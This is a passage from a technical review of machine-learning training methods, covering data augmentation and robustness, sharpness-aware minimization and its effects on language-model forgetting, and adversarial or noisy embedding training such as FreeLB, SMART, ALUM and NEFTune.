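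Mixup's effect on anomaly detection is also disputed. Many detectors treat low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, so a method that lowers confidence on familiar images can make them harder to tell from unfamiliar ones. In *RegMixup* (2022), a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 96.0% at distinguishing those images from house numbers. Training with mixup lowered the score to 87.5%, while using mixup as an additional regularizer gave 96.7%. However, *OpenOOD* (2022) rates mixup among the methods with excellent performance.

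The choice of detector probably explains part of this disagreement. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the ordinary model's 76.2%, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. Mixup and CutMix narrowed the range of the networks' highest scores, which increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Some detectors became much worse with the more accurate models, while others hardly changed.

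### When clean accuracy rises, stays the same or falls

All three outcomes occur on ImageNet. Each row below compares an augmented network with the ordinary one from the same paper. Stylized training adds photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.1% → 77.6% | 80.6 → 68.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.1% → 76.7% | 76.7 → 60.4 |
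| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.3% → 79.9% | 66.7 → 44.5 |
| ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian | 78.6% → 78.7% | 67.5 → 60.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.1% → 75.8% | 76.7 → 53.6 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 76.4% → 76.0% | 75.3 → 71.4 |
| ResNet-200, stronger noise on whole image | 78.6% → 78.1% | 67.5 → 64.4 |
| ResNet-50, stylized training | 76.1% → 72.8% | 80.6 → 73.3 |

Corruption error fell in every row, so it does not predict whether clean accuracy rises or falls. The strength of the augmentation is a better predictor. AugMix and DeepAugment each raised ResNet-50's accuracy when used alone but lowered it when combined. When noise covered the whole image, doubling its maximum level turned a 0.1-point gain on ResNet-200 into a 0.5-point loss. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that mixup with a large $\alpha$ made networks underfit their training data.

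Larger networks can handle stronger augmentation. The combination that hurt ResNet-50 helped ResNeXt-101, and Patch Gaussian hurt ResNet-50 but not ResNet-200. On spoken commands, mixup raised a small network's error from 10.3% to as much as 11.3% but lowered a larger network's error from 4.6% to as little as 3.4%. AdvProp's gains also grew with network size.

More training data seems to reduce the benefit. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues concluded that Patch Gaussian improves clean accuracy when the network is large relative to the dataset. This was true of all their CIFAR-10 networks, but only of ResNet-200 on ImageNet. The DeepAugment results also fit this pattern. DeepAugment raised average precision from 77.6 to 79.7 on a clothing dataset with 48,000 training images, but lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 69.5% on a dataset of shopfront photographs with 200,000 training images. But these datasets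 differ in much more than size, and AugMix improved results on both.

### Augmentations that began as accuracy methods

Methods for improving accuracy have also improved robustness. AutoAugment's designers optimized it for accuracy on ordinary images. In the *AugMix* experiments, a version of AutoAugment without the operations that resembled the test corruptions still lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 80.6 to 72.7 and raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points. AugMix uses operations from AutoAugment, so AugMix's accuracy gain partly reflects earlier work on accuracy.

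Some methods improve accuracy on clean images without making models more robust to corrupted ones. In the shared comparison, Cutout and CutMix raised clean accuracy by about one percentage point but hardly changed corruption error. On CIFAR-10, both slightly increased the average error on corrupted images.

### Augmentation and large-scale pretraining

Large-scale pretraining raises clean accuracy much more than these augmentations do. Hendrycks and colleagues compared DeepAugment and AugMix with pretraining on about a billion Instagram images. The pretrained ResNeXt-101 reached 82.2% accuracy, a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 from the two augmentations. The augmentations did better on artificial corruptions, with an error of 44.5 versus 51.7 for pretraining.

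Augmentation does not improve robustness to every kind of unusual image. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested models on AI-generated pictures of objects. AugMix and DeepAugment did no better than ordinary training or did worse, whereas pretraining on a large dataset helped. In *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), augmentation mostly helped with changes in appearance and slightly hurt performance on unusual shapes and poses.

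*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness and lists successors to AugMix that mix styles, positions or frequencies. There is less evidence on whether these methods still raise the clean accuracy of a model already pretrained on a very large image collection. The attack-based methods gave smaller gains after such pretraining, and random augmentation may too.

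Recent results for language models are mixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that randomly replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words helped small text classifiers but often makes large language models worse, because it changes how words are used and disrupts long-range connections. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found better results with moderate corruption. After fine-tuning on text with 50% corruption, one model could maintain 50% accuracy at up to 90% corruption, compared with 40% before, and its accuracy on clean text stayed at 99.7%. Heavier corruption during fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness less. Fine-tuning the pretrained language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on corrupted text also generally made it more robust, but the best amount of corruption depended on the task.

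## Experiments with perturbed weights and sharpness-aware minimization

Worst-case training can perturb a model's weights instead of its input. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights move slightly in the worst direction. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. SAM lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. They designed it to improve ordinary accuracy, and on images its gains have held up better than AdvProp's in comparisons at equal compute. In language models, some of its largest reported benefits appear only after fine-tuning or compression.

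### The objective and the two-gradient update

SAM solves a min-max problem much like that of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\Delta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

SAM looks for weights $\theta$ such that the training loss is low everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of $\theta$. The last term is ordinary weight decay. Adversarial training changes each image separately, whereas SAM makes a single change $\Delta$ to the weights, which affects the loss on every image in the batch. Nobody expects a real attacker to alter the weights, so the perturbation is used only to improve training.

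Foret and colleagues motivated the objective with a bound on the expected loss on new data. Stated informally, and under some technical conditions, the following holds with high probability over the choice of training set:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\Delta)+h\big(\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2/\rho^2\big)$$

The first term on the right is the training loss plus the sharpness. The function $h$ increases with the size of the weights. Its exact form depends on details of the proof, so the researchers replaced it with weight decay.

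Finding the exact worst $\Delta$ for millions of weights is impractical. Over a short distance, however, the loss is nearly linear, with $L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+\Delta^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$. The largest increase then comes from moving the full distance along the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

To this approximation, SAM adds $\rho$ times the length of the weight gradient to the loss, much as adversarial training adds a penalty on the input gradient. One update goes as follows:

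1. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute a second gradient there, on the same batch.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient.

An update therefore takes about twice the compute of an ordinary one. The exact gradient of the objective would also include terms for how $\hat\Delta$ changes with $\theta$. Foret and colleagues left those terms out to save computation, and including them made the results worse in an initial experiment.

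For example, a model with two weights might have the loss $0.5(u^2+10v^2)$, which curves ten times as strongly in $v$ as in $u$. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 10)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM first moves the weights to about $(1.01, 1.10)$, where the gradient is about $(1.01, 11.0)$, an increase of 1% in $u$ and 10% in $v$. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary gradient descent would go from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.95, 0.50)$, while SAM would go from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.95, 0.45)$. This loss has only one minimum, so SAM mainly changes the path to it. A large network has many settings of the weights that fit the training data, and SAM's larger steps in strongly curved directions can change which one training reaches.

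### Accuracy gains in image classifiers

Foret and colleagues tested SAM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with networks that other researchers had already tuned heavily. For ordinary training, they allowed up to twice as many epochs and kept the better of the two results. They repeated each experiment five times. With 200 epochs of SAM, a WideResNet had a CIFAR-100 error of 16.5%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary training. With AutoAugment, the errors were 13.6% and 15.8%, so augmentation hardly reduced SAM's gain.

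SAM helped less when combined with another regularizer, ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs a network's layers during training. With AutoAugment alone, SAM lowered the error of a larger network, PyramidNet, from 14.6% to 11.6%. With ShakeDrop added, SAM lowered the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%, a record for CIFAR-100 without extra data.

On ImageNet, the researchers trained each network for 100, 200 and 400 epochs with and without SAM. Since SAM doubles the compute per epoch, the fair comparison is with an ordinary network trained for twice as long:

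| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

These are error rates, so lower is better. With the smaller compute budget, SAM did slightly worse than ordinary training on ResNet-50 and better on the two larger networks. With the larger budget, it beat the best ordinary result for every network, by 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points. The larger networks overfitted when trained for 400 epochs with ordinary training, but were still improving with SAM.

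A developer could also use the extra compute to train a larger network. ResNet-101 takes about twice as much computation per image as ResNet-50, and its error after 200 epochs of ordinary training was 20.9%, compared with 21.4% for ResNet-50 after 200 epochs of SAM. The choice between SAM and a larger network is less clear for ResNet-101, which reached 20.2% with 100 epochs of SAM. That is about the same as the best ResNet-152 with ordinary training (20.3%), and it took less training compute.

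The gains were smaller in models pretrained on more data. When Foret and colleagues fine-tuned a very large EfficientNet pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, SAM lowered its ImageNet error from 11.8% to 11.39%. SAM later contributed to an ImageNet record set by the NFNet family of networks.

SAM helped most when many training labels were wrong. After researchers randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a small ResNet classified 26.2% of the test images correctly with ordinary training, 70.2% with mixup and 77.9% with SAM. At 20% wrong labels, the figures were 84.8%, 93.0% and 95.1%. Only one earlier method designed for wrong labels did better than SAM, and it was considerably more complex.

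Vision transformers gained more from SAM than ResNets did. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) used SAM to raise the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 5.3 points and that of Mixer-B/16, a related design without attention, by 11.0 points. With SAM, the transformers beat ResNets of similar size and speed when both were trained on ImageNet alone. However, these experiments used only simple image preprocessing. Chiang and colleagues found that strong augmentation also helps vision transformers considerably, so SAM may partly have made up for the lack of augmentation that most developers would use anyway.

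The method also improved language models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, 2021) applied it to Google's T5 models. Scores rose on the language-understanding benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE and on four question-answering datasets, with particularly large gains when training data for the task was limited.

### Whether flatness explains the gains

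The usual explanation is that SAM finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and that flat minima generalize better. SAM does find flatter minima. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured the maximum curvature of the loss as about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argue in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that neither flatness nor the bound explains the method's better accuracy. The proof of the bound concerns random changes to the weights, and extending it to the worst change only makes it looser. They compared several kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random perturbations helped marginally, and a single worst-case perturbation for the whole training set did not help substantially either. Only using a separate worst-case perturbation for each batch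 of 128 images clearly worked. The bound is loosest for that version, so ranking the versions by the bound would wrongly put this one last.

They also found that a network trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 images reached a flatter minimum than one trained normally on batches of 128, but had a higher test error on both CIFAR-10 (6.80% versus 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31% versus 25.06%). Both networks fitted the training data perfectly and used the same weight decay.

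Sharpness is also a problematic measure because it can change when the model's behaviour does not. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct product is 1. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give identical predictions. With the loss $0.5(ab-1)^2$, the curvature in the steepest direction is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second.

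In a linear classifier, sharpness can fail to distinguish between solutions. The worst weight change of length $\rho$ lowers the margin on an example $x$ by $\rho\lVert x\rVert_2$, whatever the weights are. If each example gets its own perturbation, all weights that minimize the training loss are therefore equally sharp. Input perturbations, by contrast, favour small weights.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that SAM works by changing the path of training so that it ends at a simpler solution. They prove this for a small model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights and only a few inputs matter. Many solutions fit the data perfectly, and ordinary training and SAM can both stop at any of them, but SAM reduces the influence of the starting weights during training, which leads to a solution with fewer large coefficients. As in the CIFAR experiments, the effect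 is typically stronger when each example gets its own perturbation than when all examples share one.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases in two-layer networks, depending on the data and the network's design. In the first, flatness provably leads to good generalization. In the other two, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. Methods that minimize sharpness also fail in one of these cases but succeed in the other, where something other than flatness must explain their success.

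SAM may also slow the learning of noise. In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied artificial images in which one patch carries the signal, the others contain noise, and some labels are wrong. For a fixed number of training images, ordinary training generalizes well only if the signal strength exceeds a threshold that grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. Under SAM, the required strength hardly grows, because the network learns less noise early in training. This agrees with SAM's good results when some training labels are wrong, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that with 60% of labels randomized, networks trained with SAM also began to fit the wrong labels later in training.

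SAM only approximately minimizes the highest loss near the current weights. As Chen and Zhou (2026) note in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, it computes its gradient at perturbed weights but applies it to the original ones. They argue that this works because the gradient at the perturbed weights usually points more directly towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at the original weights does. Taking more steps to find the worst point can make the direction less accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found no noticeable improvement in accuracy from taking ten steps instead of one.

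Random changes to the weights achieve little, so the direction of the perturbation matters, but solving the worst-case problem exactly does not seem necessary. Researchers agree that accuracy improves but disagree about why.

### Whether SAM also protects against attacks on the input

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained with SAM were more accurate on adversarial examples than ordinarily trained networks, and no less accurate on clean ones. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same result under AutoAttack and argues that SAM implicitly leads networks to learn more robust features.

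The two kinds of perturbation overlap somewhat, since changing either the first layer's weights or the image alters that layer's output. But SAM does not choose its perturbation to be the worst one for any particular image. Wei and colleagues attribute the different balance between accuracy and robustness to the strength of the perturbation, and recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training only under certain requirements. Both papers measure SAM's gain in robustness against ordinary training, which is a low standard. A nearly identical method, adversarial weight perturbation, instead supplements adversarial training to make it generalize better.

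### Sharpness-aware pretraining and forgetting

Developers of language models usually choose a pretraining method by the loss or benchmark scores of the base model it produces. They then fine-tune that model, and often compress it, before deploying it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* whether pretraining with SAM produces a better starting point for these later steps.

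Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can damage abilities the model already has. If pretraining has nearly reached a minimum and fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the rise in pretraining loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta+\Delta)-L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\Delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the two-weight example above, moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 in the $u$ direction and by 0.05 in the $v$ direction. A model that is flat in the direction of fine-tuning should therefore forget less. Flatness has a much more direct role here than in explaining test accuracy, because fine-tuning is itself a perturbation of the weights.

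The researchers pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on web text, using either SAM or AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which favours AdamW. They fine-tuned every model on five datasets covering code, mathematics, general instructions and music, trying many learning rates so that they could compare how much the models had forgotten when they had learned the new task equally well.

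Pretraining with SAM gave a similar or slightly higher loss than AdamW, but it greatly reduced forgetting during fine-tuning. In the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens (word fragments), fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, which is 80% less. The benefit was smallest when fine-tuning on general instructions, perhaps because they most resemble the web text used in pretraining. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining and did not shrink in the larger models.

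Watts and colleagues found that models trained with SAM forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. Long pretraining can make a model more fragile, but this result suggests that SAM did not help only by slowing training down. They did not compare the methods at equal compute, even though SAM used about twice as much per token. More AdamW training might not have closed the gap, however, because the AdamW models became more sensitive to fine-tuning the longer they trained.

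Raising the peak learning rate in ordinary AdamW training had similar benefits without any worst-case perturbation, as did shortening the annealing period, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. The best settings for later fine-tuning differed from the best settings for pretraining loss. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, while annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

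Applying SAM only during annealing kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the total compute instead of 100%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where using SAM for roughly the last tenth of training clearly improved test accuracy, but using it only early made little difference.

Watts and colleagues then tried late SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged slightly lower over ten benchmarks, at 42.9 compared with 43.2. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, its average score dropped 31% less than the AdamW version's. The drop was 22% smaller with a second mathematics dataset and 35% smaller with general instructions. Watts and colleagues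 also claim a benefit for the music dataset in their results section, but report none in their conclusion.

Compression gave a similar result. Storing each weight in four bits lowered the average score to 38.9 for the AdamW version and 40.6 for the SAM version, so SAM reduced the drop in score by 40%. Most of this difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which the AdamW version fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM version from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop from the AdamW version's original score was about 1.9 points with SAM and 2.3 without it.

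The curvature measurements support the proposed mechanism. In the models with 60 million weights, SAM lowered the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. But the formula above usually overestimated forgetting and became less accurate with more pretraining, so it is closer to a rough upper limit than a precise prediction.

### Base-model loss as a measure of capability

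SAM made OLMo-2-1B slightly less capable by the measures that developers normally use. But after fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions, the SAM version had kept more of its general abilities and learned the new task equally well. Researchers who measured only the pretraining loss or scores of the base models would have found no capabilities spillover, or even a small drop in capability, and missed the improvement in the fine-tuned models, which are the ones people would use.

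Base-model loss can also make an improvement look larger than it is. With more training, some of the small AdamW models reached a lower pretraining loss but performed worse after fine-tuning. Tests for spillover should therefore compare models after the same fine-tuning and compression.

How much this matters for leading models is uncertain. The largest model in the study had about a billion weights, and Watts and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They did not test reinforcement learning or training on human preferences, which developers also use to turn base models into assistants.

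### Cheaper versions for language models

SAM's second gradient computation limits its use in large models, so recent work has tried to get the same benefits with less computation. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) perturb and update only some of a model's layers at each step, favouring those with large gradients. In their large language model, only 21% of the weights took part in the gradient computation on average, and accuracy was comparable to that of full SAM. Training time fell by at most 25.8% across their tasks. If full SAM takes twice as long as ordinary training, even the largest of these reductions leaves the method taking about one and a half times as long as ordinary training.

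Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, apply SAM to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO is meant to make the rejected answers less likely, but it can accidentally make the preferred ones less likely too. According to their analysis, making the rejected answer less likely causes errors to grow fastest in directions of high curvature, and SAM counteracts this. They perturb only the output layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. Full SAM ran out of memory on their hardware with a model of 2.8 billion weights.

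In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the 2.8-billion-parameter model's replies to the human-chosen ones 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6%, but a perturbation ten times the best size lowered it to 29.9%.

The method also improved a safety measure. In another model, ordinary DPO reduced the share of harmful requests refused from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with the perturbed output layer raised it to 75.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 requests, which would mean the two versions of DPO differ by only three refusals. If the effect is real, the technique improves both helpfulness and refusals, which makes it attractive to developers but not an example of differential safety progress.

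Another way to avoid SAM's extra time and memory is to imitate its effect by changing the training data. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, note that a variant of SAM for language models takes over six times as long as AdamW and uses twice the memory. They analysed a simplified transformer and found that with ordinary training it learns the most prominent features of the data first, whereas with SAM it learns features more evenly. To get a similar effect without perturbing the weights, they used a small model to find the examples that take longest to learn, then repeated or augmented those examples when training the larger model with an ordinary optimizer. On mathematical reasoning, this raised the accuracy of models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights by up to 18% in relative terms.

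## Experiments with perturbed word embeddings in language models

Researchers can train language models on worst-case changes to their input, as they do with image classifiers. In 2019 and 2020, three such methods (FreeLB, SMART and ALUM) improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, whereas adversarial training usually lowered accuracy on images. Extra computation explains about half of ALUM's gain on its best-known benchmark. In larger models that write text, random noise has sometimes worked better than worst-case changes. Researchers now use adversarial training mainly to make these models refuse harmful requests.

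### Why the attack changes embeddings instead of words

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. An attacker who replaces a word may change the sentence's meaning, and with it the correct label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, note that without human checking it is unclear which replacements are safe, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

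A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it. These numbers can change by any amount, so the gradient methods used on pixels also work on them. An altered embedding usually matches no real word, so an attacker could not type it into a chatbot the way they could submit an altered photograph. Zhu and colleagues were therefore interested in how adversarial training affects accuracy, not in producing usable attacks.

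*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) suggests that changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do. This would fit Stutz and colleagues' finding that realistic perturbations help accuracy, but Liu and colleagues did not test the idea.

### FreeLB

FreeLB applies adversarial training while fine-tuning a pretrained model on a particular task. Its name, short for "free large-batch", refers to a way of saving computation. The backward pass in each PGD step can also supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training discards those weight gradients until the attack is finished. FreeLB averages them over all $K$ steps and then updates the weights once, which approximately minimizes

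$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(\theta,\, e(x)+\delta_t,\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of embeddings for text $x$, $\delta_0$ is a small random change, and $\delta_t$ is the change after $t$ attack steps. The model therefore trains on weak and strong versions of the attack together. With three steps, an update takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one.

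Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in hidden words, and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on far more text. The overall GLUE score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for the smaller version of BERT, and from 88.5 to 88.8 for an ensemble of large RoBERTa models. Gains were biggest on small datasets. RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, has only 2,500 training examples, and RoBERTa's median accuracy on it over five runs rose from 85.6% to 88.1%. On a commonsense question benchmark, accuracy rose by 1.25 points on the development data, but on the test data it was only 0.1 points above the published RoBERTa result.

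As in pyramid training for images, dropout affected the results. FreeLB switches off the same random units at every attack step, and its RTE accuracy fell to 87.1% when the units varied between steps.

FreeLB made the loss more stable around each example, but more stable models were not always more accurate. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, small perturbations could raise the loss about 20 times as much after PGD training as after ordinary training, yet the PGD model scored higher (70.8 versus 69.9). On a paraphrase task, the FreeLB model was the most stable but scored half a point lower than the ordinarily trained model.

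### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined the virtual adversarial loss with a second penalty that has no attacker:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)+\mu D(\theta,\bar\theta)$$

$R$ measures how far the worst small change to the embeddings can move the model's prediction. $D$ measures how far the current predictions have moved from those of $\bar\theta$, a running average of earlier weights. The second penalty keeps fine-tuning from changing the pretrained model too quickly.

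With SMART, BERT's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a task like RTE with 393,000 training examples, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE itself. Jiang and colleagues then removed each penalty in turn:

| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial penalty only | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| Slow-change penalty only | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6% | 71.2% |

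Most of the gain on the large dataset depended on the adversarial penalty. The gain was much larger on the small dataset, and either penalty was enough to produce it, evidently because BERT was overfitting the 2,500 examples so badly that almost any regularization would help.

More data raised RTE accuracy more than either penalty did. Training BERT on several language tasks together raised its RTE accuracy to 79.1%, and adding SMART raised it to 81.2%. With 549 examples from SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, BERT reached 52.5%. Training it on related tasks beforehand raised this to 82.1%, and SMART added 0.6 points.

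### ALUM and its time-matched control

FreeLB and SMART act only during fine-tuning. ALUM, the method of Liu and colleagues, also applies to pretraining, when a model acquires most of its general ability. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell\big(f(e(x);\theta),\,y\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(e(x)+\delta;\theta),\,f(e(x);\theta)\big)\Big],$$

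where $f$ gives the model's predictions and $\ell$ is the loss. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the virtual adversarial loss, which uses the model's own prediction as the label.

Using the model's own prediction suits pretraining because the hidden word is often only one of several reasonable answers. If the hidden word in "She drank a cup of ___" was "tea", "coffee" would also have been fine. Training against attacks on the label "tea" would push the model to predict only that word, while ALUM only trains the model to keep the probabilities it already assigned. Liu and colleagues found that a heavy penalty worked well in pretraining, and set $\alpha$ to 10 there and to 1 in fine-tuning.

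One training step goes as follows:

1. Add a tiny random change $\delta$ to the embeddings.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two predictions with respect to $\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ along that gradient, then cut any entry larger than $\varepsilon$ (0.00001) back to the limit.
4. Compute the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ times the adversarial loss, and update the weights on their sum.

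Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, but the researchers ran them once to save time. Also to save time, they pretrained normally for the first 500,000 steps and used the attack only for the last 500,000. This curriculum made SMART's slow-change penalty largely unnecessary, so they dropped it.

The ALUM experiments are unusual in this literature because they include a control for training time. They compare BERT models pretrained on Wikipedia for one million ordinary steps, for 1.6 million ordinary steps, and for one million steps with ALUM in the second half. An adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than an ordinary step. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the ALUM run is equivalent to about 1.67 million ordinary steps, which is close to the 1.6 million in the longer ordinary run.

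All three models then underwent the same ordinary fine-tuning. SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, and its F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. MNLI has one test set from the same kinds of text as its training data and another from different kinds.

| Pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | MNLI, same kinds of text | MNLI, other kinds |
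|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% | 86.1% |

Longer training alone produced 1.1 of the 2.3 points that ALUM seemed to gain on SQuAD 1.1. It accounted for a smaller share of the gain on other benchmarks, about a third on SQuAD 2.0 and between a quarter and two fifths on MNLI. The remaining gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points are good evidence that ALUM itself improved a general-purpose model of this size. ALUM also improved recognition of biomedical names by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but those comparisons did not include a control model trained for longer without ALUM.

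Liu and colleagues next continued pretraining RoBERTa for 100,000 steps. For the large version, ordinary continued training barely changed MNLI accuracy (90.2% before, 90.3% after), while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. On the other GLUE tasks, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.3. The text came from RoBERTa's original training data, so the control shows that repeating old data no longer helped. Training on new text with the same amount of computation might have worked better.

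### NEFTune and random noise

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, left out the attack altogether. They added random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns from example requests and answers. For a text of $N$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, every number changes by

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{Nd}}\,u, \qquad u \text{ random between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

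This scaling rule comes from FreeLB and related work. With $a = 5$, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the noise changes each number by at most about 0.0035. That is several hundred times ALUM's limit, though different models' embeddings may be on different scales. Even so, the closest real token to each noisy embedding was always the original one. The method needs no extra gradients, so it adds almost no computation.

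The main test was AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. With GPT-4 as judge, adding noise during training on the Alpaca dataset raised the win rate of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 29.8% to 64.7%. The win rate rose by 8 to 9 points with three better datasets, and a 70-billion-weight model improved from 75.0% to 88.8%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change.

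The headline gain depends heavily on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the Alpaca models, the win rate rose from 48.3% to 62.6%, which is less than half the headline gain. Jain and colleagues also chose the best of three noise levels by its score on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark they used to measure the gain.

Answer length is a more serious problem. Noise almost tripled the average answer of the Alpaca model, from 375 to 1,062 characters, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. To check this, the researchers made an ordinary LLaMA-1 model write more:

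| LLaMA-1-7B trained on Alpaca | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| Ordinary, prevented from stopping early | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| With noise | 62.0% | 1,058 |

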